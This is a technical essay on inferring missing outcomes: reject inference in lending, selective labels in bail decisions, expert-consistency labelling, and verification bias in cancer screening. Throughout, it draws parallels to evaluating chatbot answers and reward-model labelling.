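Every way of handling rejected applicants relies on an assumption in place of the missing data. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, worked out what the common methods assume. Even leaving rejected applicants out relies on assumptions. It is sound if the lender decided only on recorded characteristics and the model has the right form, because accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics would then be equally likely to repay.

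**Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter** assumes that the lender never refuses a good borrower. Each past refusal then counts as evidence for refusing similar applicants in future. A chatbot developer makes the same mistake in reverse by counting every answer without a complaint as good.

**Extrapolation** trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to fill in outcomes for the rejected ones, and then trains again on both. It assumes that what the model learned from accepted applicants also holds for rejected ones. One version enters a rejected applicant with a predicted 30% chance of default as 30% defaulter and 70% repayer. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that for logistic regression, the standard scorecard model, retraining this way returns exactly the original scorecard, because the new labels match what the model already predicts.

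Another version records only the more likely outcome, so the person with a 30% risk is counted as having repaid. This does change the model, but it makes the model biased and pushes its predictions towards 0 and 1. Since defaults are fairly rare in most loan data, nearly all the rejected applicants may be counted as good borrowers. A third version, parcelling, raises the predicted risk of rejected applicants by a "prudence factor". A factor of 1.15, which Ehrhardt and colleagues describe as common in-house practice, turns a 20% risk into 23%. The factor reflects the lender's belief about how much its staff knew, which the lender's data can't test.

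Extrapolation has also been used to check past decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a scorecard on approved Malaysian businesses and applied it to 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of them high risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But the scorecard's agreement with the earlier decisions is weak evidence that they were right, because its training data included no outcomes for rejected businesses.

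**Reweighting** applies inverse probability weighting to loans. In an example from *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019), if a lender rejects 80% of a certain kind of applicant, each accepted applicant of that kind counts as five people. The method assumes that recorded characteristics fully explain acceptance, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of being accepted. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that lenders never finance people without a job, so there are no accepted applicants of that kind to give extra weight to.

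Overlap is poor when a lender accepts some kinds of applicant only rarely. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. The largest weight on an application was 307, and the weighted data carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted applications. Dropping the new customers would have made the estimates more stable, but they are the applicants a lender most needs to know about.

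### Heckman's correction and the search for a usable variable

The methods that assume data are missing at random fail if the lending decision depended on something outside the records. A loan officer may know of a court judgment, or may have met the applicant and been impressed. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, describe the problem as a missing variable that links acceptance with repayment. The economist James Heckman proposed a two-stage correction for this kind of problem in 1979.

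In the first stage, the lender uses all applications to estimate each person's chance of acceptance. Someone who had only a 10% chance on paper and still got a loan probably had something unrecorded in their favour. Someone with a 90% chance needed no such help. If these unrecorded influences follow a bell curve, their average among accepted applicants is

λ = φ(a) / Φ(a)

Here Φ(a) is the chance of acceptance, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. λ is about 1.8 for a 10% chance of acceptance, 0.8 for 50% and 0.2 for 90%. In the second stage, the lender fits the repayment model to accepted applicants with λ as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates how strongly the unrecorded influences on acceptance and repayment are correlated. The lender leaves the λ term out when it scores a new applicant.

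The correction assumes that the two sets of unrecorded influences follow a joint normal distribution. It works much better if the lender also has data on something that affected acceptance but not repayment, such as a temporary shortage of money to lend. Otherwise λ is only a curved function of the characteristics already in the model, and the result depends heavily on the normality assumption. Mancisidor and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether the method helps. Its critics say it fails when selection is strong, which is when a lender would most want to use it.

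Another approach is to look for a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the decision. Bücker proves that a lender's records will not contain one if the lender decided with a scorecard optimised to predict repayment. Such a scorecard uses every characteristic that improves its predictions, so the characteristics it leaves out don't help predict repayment beyond those it already uses.

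The German data show how uncertain an estimate can be when the shadow variable is weak. In 2013, Bücker and his colleagues used months at the current address, which turned out to carry almost no information about repayment. They estimated that a good borrower's odds of acceptance were about 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's new 95% range for that ratio runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he does not claim that even this range has exactly 95% coverage.

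### Self-learning

Self-learning extrapolates from accepted applicants to rejected ones in small steps. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas et al., 2019) describes the standard procedure. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to score the rejected ones. It labels only the rejected applicants with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats this with the rest.

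The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, but in lending the previous scorecard separated them. The model can be confident and wrong about people unlike any it has seen, and training on those wrong labels makes further errors more likely. This can go wrong quickly, as in *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (2026), where a recommendation model that trained on all its own generated data improved slightly in the first round and then collapsed.

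Tests on accepted applicants leave out rejected applicants, just as the training data does, so it is hard to tell which of these methods works. Ehrhardt and colleagues used three loan portfolios from a large French lender and hid the outcomes of borrowers whom a stricter rule would have refused. None of the methods did better on all three portfolios than ordinary logistic regression fitted to accepted borrowers. The test could include only people the lender had accepted. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that a lender would have to finance people it normally turns away to compare the methods on real refusals.

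### A lender that approved loans at random

Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, without the usual screening. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the company's records, which also cover 39,579 applications accepted in the ordinary way and 18,047 rejected ones, with 2,409 characteristics for each. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Among ordinary accepted loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random ones.

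Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious form of self-learning, which they call bias-aware self-learning:

1. A filter removes the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable. It also removes the most similar, who would add little information.
2. A simple logistic regression labels a random part of the remainder, and only where it is confident. It labels more people bad than good, since rejected applicants are riskier on average.
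3. A more powerful model, built from many decision trees, trains on the accepted applicants and the newly labelled ones.
4. The process stops when an estimate of performance on all applicants no longer improves.

Using different models for labelling and scoring makes a model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. The filter contributed most of the gain. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) also uses outlier detection to choose which rejected applicants to label.

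The table shows how scorecards trained with each method performed on the random loans. The bad rate is the average among the applicants each scorecard would approve if it accepted between 20% and 40% of all applicants.

| Method | What stands in for the missing outcomes | Bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all rejected as bad | The lender never refused a good borrower | 31.4% |
| Extrapolation, likelier outcome only | The model's guesses hold for rejected applicants | 24.6% |
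| Parcelling | A guess at how much riskier they are | 24.0% |
| Ignore rejected applicants | People alike on paper repay alike | 23.9% |
| Heckman, two-step | A joint normal distribution of unrecorded influences | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | People alike on paper repay alike, and every kind has some chance of acceptance | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Confident guesses are right for moderately unfamiliar people | 22.1% |

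Bias-aware self-learning would have led to about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 approved than ignoring the rejected applicants. The standard errors are about 0.2 percentage points, so the differences among the four methods that scored between 23.5% and 24.0% mean little. The bivariate probit model, which is related to Heckman's method, did much worse, at 30.2%.

Monedo approved loans automatically, which probably kept unrecorded information out of most decisions and so favoured methods that assume data are missing at random. In a simulation where staff overrode the scorecard based on a hidden characteristic, Heckman's correction outperformed bias-aware self-learning when they overrode more than about a fifth of decisions. Even in the simulation without overrides, bias-aware self-learning recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to the missing outcomes.

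### Why better evaluation paid more

Kozodoi and colleagues got larger gains from changing how the lender tests a scorecard. Their Bayesian evaluation adds rejected applicants to the test data and randomly draws whether each one defaults, using probabilities from an earlier scorecard. It repeats the draws many times and averages the performance of the scorecard being tested.

Suppose a new scorecard would approve 100 people in a test set. The lender had previously accepted 60 of them, and 12 defaulted. It had rejected the other 40, and the old scorecard gave each of them a 50% chance of default. Using only known outcomes, the bad rate is 12 in 60, or 20%. The Bayesian method adds about 20 expected defaults among the 40 rejected applicants, which makes the bad rate 32%.

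On Monedo's random loans, estimates of the bad rate from accepted applicants alone had a root-mean-square error of 3.6 percentage points. The error was 3.2 points with reweighting and 1.3 with the Bayesian method. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with predicted outcomes, had an error of 11.7 points. In the simulation, evaluation on accepted applicants predicted a bad rate of about 1% when the true rate was 21%.

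The measured gain in profit depends on how a lender uses the estimates. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount due on each default. By their formula, bias-aware self-learning added $2.97 per loan compared with reweighting and about $3.90 compared with ignoring rejected applicants. Using Bayesian evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept added $29.27 per loan.

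The tenfold difference needs some caution because it compares a choice of training method with a choice of acceptance rate, which may matter more to profits. The larger figure also conflicts with another in the same paper. A gain of $29.27 on a $375 loan is 7.8 cents per dollar lent, but the paper gives 5.67 cents as the maximum gain from Bayesian evaluation. Even that is well above the maximum of 2.07 cents for bias-aware self-learning.

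Uncertain guesses should help more in evaluating a scorecard than in training one. An evaluation needs the number of defaults to be about right, so an applicant wrongly counted as bad can cancel out another wrongly counted as good. Training depends on which applicants default, and wrong labels can teach the scorecard a false pattern. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants improved the scorecard, while labelling all of them added enough noise to weaken it.

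A faulty evaluation can also waste the benefit of better training, because it may lead the lender to choose the wrong model. In the 2019 study, Kozodoi and colleagues ranked a set of scorecards by their performance on accepted applicants and again by their performance on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing the scorecard that did best on accepted applicants was little better than choosing at random.

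Bayesian evaluation still depends on the earlier scorecard's estimates for people whose outcomes nobody saw. In the simulations, it outperformed evaluation on accepted applicants even when those estimates were poor, but it became less accurate when unrecorded information had influenced the decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues could confirm that it worked at Monedo only because of the 1,967 random loans. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving only 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to tell how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

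### When a language model labels unrated answers

Most chatbot answers have no rating. A developer can have a language model supply the missing ratings, which is a form of self-learning. If the labelling model is closely related to the chatbot, or was trained on similar data, it will probably make some of the same mistakes, which will end up in the training labels.

Suppose 100 users have signs of a stroke and 100 have worsening asthma. All of them need emergency care, and none rates the chatbot's answer. The chatbot wrongly reassures 30 of the stroke patients and 70 of the asthma patients. The labelling model recognises every stroke, but it treats anyone who can still speak in full sentences as able to wait. It therefore correctly marks the 30 stroke reassurances as wrong, but marks the 70 asthma reassurances as right and the 30 asthma warnings as false alarms. If the chatbot then learns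 to follow these labels exactly, the results are as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke patients wrongly reassured | 30 | 0 |
| Asthma patients wrongly reassured | 70 | 100 |
| Errors according to the labelling model | 60 | 0 |
| Actual errors | 100 | 100 |

The developer sees all 60 known errors disappear, but the true number of errors has not changed. The labels helped with strokes, where the labelling model was more accurate than the chatbot. They did harm with asthma, because they counted silence as approval and penalized the chatbot's correct warnings.

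Labels that a reward model produces itself don't improve it, even in the harmless case. The Bradley-Terry formula is a logistic regression on the difference between two scores, so Ehrhardt and colleagues' result applies to it. If a trained reward model labels unrated comparisons with its own probabilities, the labels match its predictions, so training on them doesn't change the model.

Keeping only confident labels would not solve the problem, because a shared blind spot can produce confident labels. The small Apple model that Pandey and colleagues tested was also about equally confident in its right and wrong factual answers. The filter from bias-aware self-learning might help by leaving out answers unlike any that people have rated, but it would leave those answers uncorrected.

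The lesson about evaluation carries over more easily. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems in which language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. The reported gains were too high because the same test items were used both to choose the best version and to measure it. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 separate items removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Software could check the answers to those tasks, but for a chatbot's reassurances, someone would first have to establish which ones were right.

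An evaluation like Monedo's would also need a realistic error rate for unrated answers. An estimate based on complaints would be far too low, because users seldom report false reassurances. The developer needs to base the estimate on a sample of the answers that people have checked.

### Where lending differs from chatbots

A lender knows exactly which repayment outcomes are missing, because each refusal is one decision about one loan. LendingClub, for example, could list all 337,277 applications it refused in 2012, with the amount requested and the applicant's credit score or risk score. A chatbot operator has a log of its answers but may not know which reassurances mattered. The same question about chest pain can come from a patient, a worried relative or a student. One conversation can contain several reassurances, and the user may have acted on only one or ignored them all. The operator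 therefore has to decide which answers to count before estimating how often false reassurance does harm.

The data are also missing for a different reason. A lender like Monedo uses a scorecard to select applicants, so it knows what information determined which outcomes it would see. With a chatbot, whether a user reports an error depends largely on whether they notice it. Methods that assume data are missing at random should therefore work less well for chatbots than they did at Monedo.

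A refused loan never has a repayment outcome, so lenders sometimes use a substitute, such as how the applicant repaid other debts. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia) tested this practice on a national sample of American credit records. The chatbot operator is better off in this respect, because a reassured patient does have an outcome, whether or not the operator ever hears of it. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses the same advantage in cryptocurrency trading. When a trading program declines to buy a token, the token's price keeps moving, so the program can check later whether it should have bought.

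A chatbot operator may also have a shadow variable that a lender lacks, which is the agreement between several answers to the same question. Pandey and colleagues found that this agreement helps predict whether an answer is right, and a user who sees only one answer can't react to it. Agreement would still fail as a shadow variable if, for example, the questions that produce disagreement come from users who are less able to spot a mistake. Agreement also couldn't replace reports altogether, because the method needs every kind of answer to have some chance of receiving a verdict.

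A lender can learn whether the applicants it would refuse would repay only by risking money on loans to them, but the operator of an AI model can have a doctor judge a reassuring answer without changing what any user receives.

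## Bail decisions: comparing strict and lenient judges

Judges who decide on bail have the same gap in their records as lenders. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or has to wait in jail. The court later learns whether a released defendant missed a hearing or committed another crime, but it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Courts have an advantage over banks because many judges handle similar cases, some are much stricter than others, and chance often decides which judge a defendant gets. Lenient judges therefore release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes for those people fill part of the gap.

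Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) asked in *The Selective Labels Problem* how to tell whether an algorithm predicts better than a judge when judges' decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. This is harder than it was at a lender like Monedo, where a scorecard made most of the decisions, because judges see things that are never recorded.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty come to court with relatives who promise to bring them back, and 10% of these would fail to return if released. The other fifty come alone, and 50% of them would fail. If the judge releases only those with relatives, the court's data contain five failures among 50 people, and an algorithm trained on them predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this record. If the court then follows the algorithm and releases everyone, 30 of the 100 fail. Inverse probability weighting doesn't help because the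 outcomes are missing not at random. It counts each released defendant twice, which leaves the estimate at 10%.

### What the records show without any assumptions

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 600 fail. If everyone in jail would have behaved well, releasing all 1,000 would have led to 120 failures. If everyone in jail would have failed, it would have led to 520. The failure rate under universal release therefore lies between 12% and 52%. In general, if judges release n of N defendants and k of them fail, the limits are

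k/N and (k + N − n)/N

The width of the range always equals the share of cases without an outcome, here 40 percentage points. The 20% failure rate among released defendants lies inside the range, but the data don't make it more likely than any other value there. The same calculation gave the range of 2% to 89% for LendingClub.

For a chatbot, the range can be almost useless. Suppose it gives 10,000 reassurances, someone follows up 500 of them, and 10 turn out to be wrong. The error rate then lies between 0.1% and 95.1%. Following up 5,000 out of 100,000 would leave the range just as wide. But if the operator had chosen the 500 at random, the same 10 errors would give an estimated rate of about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%.

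Assumptions can narrow the range. If judges do no worse than chance, the people they jail would fail at least as often as the people they release, and the lower limit for the defendants rises from 12% to 20%. For the chatbot, we could similarly assume that answers with a follow-up are at least as likely to be wrong as the rest, because users who get worse are more likely to write back. That would cut the upper limit from 95.1% to 2%. But this assumption could easily be false. If the 500 users were those well enough to answer a survey, the others may have received more wrong answers, and the upper limit of 2% would be far too low.

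### Contraction, step by step

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that compares an algorithm with a judge using only known outcomes. It starts from the most lenient judge, whose records have the fewest missing outcomes.

Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 90% of the defendants, and 180 of those 900 fail. The strict judge releases 70%, and 120 of those 700 fail. We want to know whether an algorithm that also released 70% would do better than the strict judge.

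1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk, without seeing their outcomes.
3. Treat the 200 riskiest as if they had gone to jail. Together with the 100 whom the lenient judge did jail, that makes 300 in jail and 700 released.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 700 and divide by 1,000.
5. Compare the result with the strict judge's rate, which is 120 in 1,000, or 12%.

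If 90 of the 200 riskiest defendants failed, 90 failures remain and the failure rate is 9%. The algorithm would then have prevented 30 more failures than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. With 1,000 cases per judge, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is about 1.4 percentage points, so a real study needs more cases.

The comparison is fair only if both judges had similar defendants, which near-random assignment ensures. Suppose the lenient judge handled mostly minor charges, and those defendants were two thirds as likely to fail as the strict judge's. In the strict judge's caseload, the algorithm would result in about 135 failures, more than the judge's own 120. The algorithm's apparent advantage would have come entirely from the lenient judge's easier cases.

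Contraction tests a mixed system in which the lenient judge jails 100 people and the algorithm chooses another 200. An algorithm working alone might release some of those 100. Suppose it would release 20 of them and instead jail 20 people whom the mixed system released, five of whom failed. That leaves 85 known failures, and the 20 newly released people would add between 0 and 20 more. The failure rate would then be between 8.5% and 10.5%, still below the strict judge's 12%. The range widens as the algorithm disagrees more with the lenient judge about whom to jail.

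Contraction also can't evaluate a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. For example, if no judge in a court releases more than half of defendants, the court's records can't show how a rule that releases 70% would perform.

### What the bail studies found

Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that this line of work showed that algorithms can outperform some judges in bail cases at reducing new offences.

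The best-known results come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These percentages are less certain than a contraction result. A rule that jails as many people as before, but different ones, releases some defendants whom judges jailed. Nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released, so the simulation has to estimate it.

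Judges might also have been trying to prevent something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who cares mainly about violence could look like a poor predictor of missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues found that using the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This makes it harder to explain the algorithm's advantage by the judges' other goals, although judges may have aims that neither crime figures nor racial disparities capture.

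A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan covered 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, the standard model of rational choice under risk, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This suggests many judges could benefit from better predictions, though most may still decide consistently with this model.

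### Using the choice of judge as an instrument

Contraction compares an algorithm with a judge, but it does not estimate how many defendants would fail if judges released everyone. Chen and colleagues, who call contraction a heuristic, work out when differences between judges can answer that kind of question. They treat the assignment of judges as an instrument, an economist's term for something that affects whether we see an outcome but is unrelated to what the outcome would be. This requires four conditions:

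- Judges release different shares of defendants who have the same record.
- Among defendants with the same record, the assignment of a judge is unrelated to unrecorded facts and to what the defendant would do if released.
- The judge affects what the court records about the outcome only by deciding on release.
- Every defendant has some chance of release, even taking unrecorded facts into account. This is the overlap condition.

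Random assignment satisfies most, but not all, of the second condition. For example, if lenient judges also order electronic monitoring, the same person may be less likely to fail under a lenient judge than under a strict one.

Suppose that all the defendants in the contraction example have the same record. If we pool the two judges' cases, we have 300 failures among 1,600 released defendants and 400 unknown outcomes, so the failure rate under universal release could be anywhere from 15% to 35%. Using random assignment as an instrument narrows this range, because both groups of 1,000 should have the same underlying rate apart from chance. That rate must be between 18% and 28% to fit the lenient judge's records, and between 12% and 42% to fit the strict judge's. Only rates from 18% to 28% fit both, a range half as wide as the one from pooling.

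Getting a single number takes a further assumption. Among people with the same record, the effect of the judge on a person's chance of release must be unrelated to how risky that person is. Chen and colleagues prove that, if this holds, the failure rate equals the covariance between the judge and observed failures, divided by the covariance between the judge and release. With two judges, this is simply the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases:

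(180 − 120) / (900 − 700) = 30%

The 30% estimate can't be right, because the lenient judge's records rule out anything above 28%. It is the failure rate of only the 200 extra people released. Strict judges jail these people because they look risky, so they are a poor guide to defendants in general. Chen and colleagues describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong. When those conditions fail, they train a classifier to keep its worst-case error low across all the values the data allow.

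Another way to estimate the overall failure rate is to extend the trend across real judges to a hypothetical judge who releases nearly everyone, since that judge's records would show the rate directly. In the example, the lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 60 extra failures, a rate of 30%. If the remaining 100 defendants failed at the same rate, there would be 210 failures in total, or 21%. If they were riskier, the true figure would be higher.

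| Method | Main assumption | Failure rate if judges released everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from pooled records | None | 15% to 35% |
| Limits from each judge's records | Random assignment | 18% to 28% |
| Trend across judges | The last people released would fail as often as those just before them | 21% |
| Covariance formula | The judge's effect on release is unrelated to risk | 30%, which the records rule out |

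Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the near-random assignment of New York's bail judges to correct for missing outcomes. They built algorithms that eliminated the form of discrimination they measured and also predicted misconduct more accurately. A court that corrects for missing outcomes may therefore not have to accept worse predictions to be fair.

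### When judges differ in accuracy as well as strictness

Following a trend across judges works only if they differ mainly in how strict they are. *Multi margin selection in leniency designs* describes the standard framework as ranking decision-makers on a single scale from strict to lenient. But two judges can release the same share of defendants and choose different people, because one is better at recognising risk.

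*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong, using civil liability instead of bail. Three judges each hear 1,000 cases, and in 600 of them the defendant was negligent.

| Judge | Negligent people held liable | Careful people held liable | All defendants held liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Least accurate | 55% | 45% | 51% |

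The judge who holds the most people liable overall holds the fewest careful people liable. In the example, a wrongful verdict raises a careful person's chance of later being negligent from 10% to 20%. Suppose also that a verdict doesn't affect people who were already negligent. Of the 400 careful people, 42 are later negligent under the most accurate judge and 58 under the least accurate.

No liability verdict reduced anyone's chance of later negligence, and some increased it. But the judge with 80 more liability verdicts has 16 fewer cases of later negligence. A researcher who sees only the judges' overall strictness might divide 16 by 80 and conclude that each verdict reduces the chance of later negligence by 20 percentage points.

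Contraction is less vulnerable to this problem. It counts failures among people whom the lenient judge released, so the two judges don't need to agree about who is risky. Random assignment is enough for a fair comparison between the mixed system and the strict judge.

### Filling in outcomes where experts agree

Methods that depend on disagreement between judges cannot be used when every judge makes the same decision. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases them, overlap fails, and even lenient judges' records contain no evidence of what these defendants would have done if released.

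De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed using agreement among experts as evidence. They tested the idea on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. A worker decides whether each call warrants an investigation. If the worker decides it does, the records later show whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. Otherwise, that outcome is missing.

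The method first trains a model to predict the workers' decisions. No data is missing at this step, because the county records every decision. The researchers label a call as safe if the model gives it less than a 5% chance of an investigation, which they take as a sign that workers consistently dismiss such calls. They then train a second model on the observed outcomes and these labels. If the remaining unobserved outcomes are missing at random, the researchers can also use inverse probability weighting to correct for them.

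The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables for each referral. Filling in outcomes did not change overall predictive performance on the real data, probably because workers confidently dismissed few calls. It made a large difference in a partly artificial version, where the researchers set the outcomes so that workers were right about the calls they confidently dismissed. There, a model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on those calls, but this was visible only when the test data included the filled-in outcomes.

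That artificial test shows what the method can achieve when the experts are right, but not whether they are right. Judges may also agree for reasons other than a shared prediction. When a law bars release, judges have to agree, so their agreement is not evidence about whether a particular defendant would have failed. Labelling everyone in that group as a failure would train the model to reproduce the law, while its output would be read as a prediction of behaviour.

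Usually only one expert sees each case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address this in a later version of the work, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They again train a model on past decisions, then estimate how much each expert's decisions influenced a given prediction. They infer agreement only if the model is confident and its prediction depends on the decisions of many experts, not just one prolific worker.

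This version also uses agreement to correct a different weakness in the data, which is that removal from the home is only one sign that a child was at risk. A family may need help without needing separation. The researchers identified calls that workers treated as high risk but a model trained on removals did not, and their method significantly improved precision for these calls.

Both versions depend on the experts being right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that shared mistakes or biases could also produce agreement, and that the observed data alone generally can't distinguish these from expertise. They suggest checking whether the decisions differ between demographic groups, but say this check is not conclusive.

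### Comparing two rules when outcomes are missing

An institution may not need to know exactly how often its algorithm is wrong if it can show that another would be better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies such comparisons for algorithms that affect two groups of people. An algorithm is on the paper's "frontier" if no alternative improves its accuracy for either group, or its fairness, without making one of the others worse.

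Their October 2026 draft shows that some comparisons require no assumption about why outcomes are missing. Accuracy means the share of correct classifications, and fairness means giving favourable decisions to similar shares of both groups. The researchers check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

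A simpler case shows why this can work. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have known outcomes, and rule A misclassifies 100 of them while rule B misclassifies 70. Across all 1,000 people, A's error rate is between 10% and 50%, and B's is between 7% and 47%. These ranges overlap almost completely, but both depend on the same 400 unknown outcomes. If the two rules make the same prediction for each of those 400 people, B makes exactly 30 fewer errors. If they disagree about 20 of them, exactly one rule is wrong about each, so B makes between 10 and 50 fewer errors. B is certain to be better if the rules disagree about fewer than 30 of the 400.

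A developer could use the same reasoning to compare two models that classify answers as safe or unsafe, and would need new verdicts only on the answers on which the models disagree. But if both models wrongly accept the same reassurances, the comparison would still identify the better model but would not reveal those errors.

Liu and colleagues can recover the exact frontier for any measure of accuracy and fairness if outcomes are missing at random and there is enough overlap. Under these conditions, their estimator uses inverse probability weighting. The paper doesn't yet include applications to real data.

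### Reviewers in the place of judges

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem as evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. Chatbot developers face a similar problem and could use the bail methods if they had an equivalent of strict and lenient judges.

Ordinary users are a poor equivalent of the judges because each user rates only their own conversations, and a demanding user may also ask harder questions. If one user complains more than another, the developer can't tell whether that user is stricter or received worse answers.

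Paid reviewers are more suitable because the developer can assign answers to them at random. This would be easier than in a court, but the developer would still have to arrange it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline workers on night or weekend shifts may receive very different calls than workers on other shifts. Reviewers who work at different times or choose their own tasks could likewise see different kinds of answers.

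The reviewer's decision must also determine whether anyone finds out if an answer is correct. Choosing between two answers doesn't do that, since both may be wrong. Suppose instead that reviewers read reassurances and refer doubtful ones to a doctor, whose verdict we accept as correct. Referral then reveals the truth, as release does in a bail case, so a suspicious reviewer who refers many answers corresponds to a lenient judge who releases many defendants.

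Suppose two reviewers are each randomly assigned 1,000 reassurances. The trusting reviewer refers 100 to a doctor, who finds 15 wrong. The suspicious reviewer refers 300, and the doctor finds 25 wrong. A developer could use contraction to test an automatic filter by having it choose the 100 most doubtful of the suspicious reviewer's 300 referrals. If 20 of those are wrong, the suspicious reviewer and the filter together find more errors per referral than the trusting reviewer does. This comparison would help the developer decide how to use doctors' limited time.

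Estimating the overall error rate is much harder. The suspicious reviewer's results show only that it is between 2.5% and 72.5%, because 700 answers remain unchecked. Extending the trend across reviewers gives an estimate of 6%. The suspicious reviewer's 200 extra referrals contained 10 more errors, a rate of 5%, and applying that rate to the remaining 700 answers adds 35 errors, for a total of 60. But this estimate extends the trend from 30% of the answers to all of them, whereas in the bail example it had to cover only the last 10% of defendants.

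The trend also depends on the assumption that reviewers differ only in how suspicious they are. One reviewer might refer answers that sound dismissive, while another looks for missing warning signs. The second could find more errors with fewer referrals, and a line through their results would be as misleading as the line through the three liability judges' results.

None of these methods can reveal an error that every reviewer misses. Suppose some reassurances explain away an early sign of severe asthma so convincingly that no reviewer refers them. The doctor would find the same 15 and 25 errors whether the 2,000 answers contained none of these reassurances or several hundred. A stricter reviewer with the same training might not help, because stricter reviewers refer more of the answers that look doubtful, and these reassurances don't look doubtful. Overlap fails for them, as it does for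 defendants whom no judge releases.

Filling in labels where reviewers agree would make this worse. All the reviewers pass these answers, so the method would treat them as confirmed safe and the reward model would learn to score them highly. A developer could give such answers some chance of referral by adding reviewers with different knowledge, such as lung specialists. If the specialists also miss the error, only what later happens to the patient can reveal it.

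## Breast screening: counting cancers found after a clear result

Breast screening programmes routinely find out what later happened to women who had a clear result. A woman whose mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks normal goes home without further tests, so nobody knows at the time whether the radiologists missed a cancer. But a cancer that keeps growing usually causes symptoms eventually. When a clinic diagnoses it, the programme can look up the woman's last result and record that it was clear. Until then, researchers can only estimate the number of missed cancers by checking some of the women with clear results.

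### Why a test looks too good when doctors check only positive results

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. To measure either, researchers have to know who has the disease, which for cancer usually requires a biopsy. Doctors recommend biopsies mainly for people who test positive, so most missed cancers are not counted. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain this problem, called verification bias, using the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Men get a biopsy only if their PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer.

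Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test and 1,000 test positive. Doctors check all 1,000 and find 80 cancers. They also check a random sample of 450 of the 9,000 people who tested negative and find one cancer.

| Test result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all 1,000 checked | 80 | 920 |
| Negative, 450 checked | 1 | 449 |
| Negative, estimate for all 9,000 | 20 | 8,980 |

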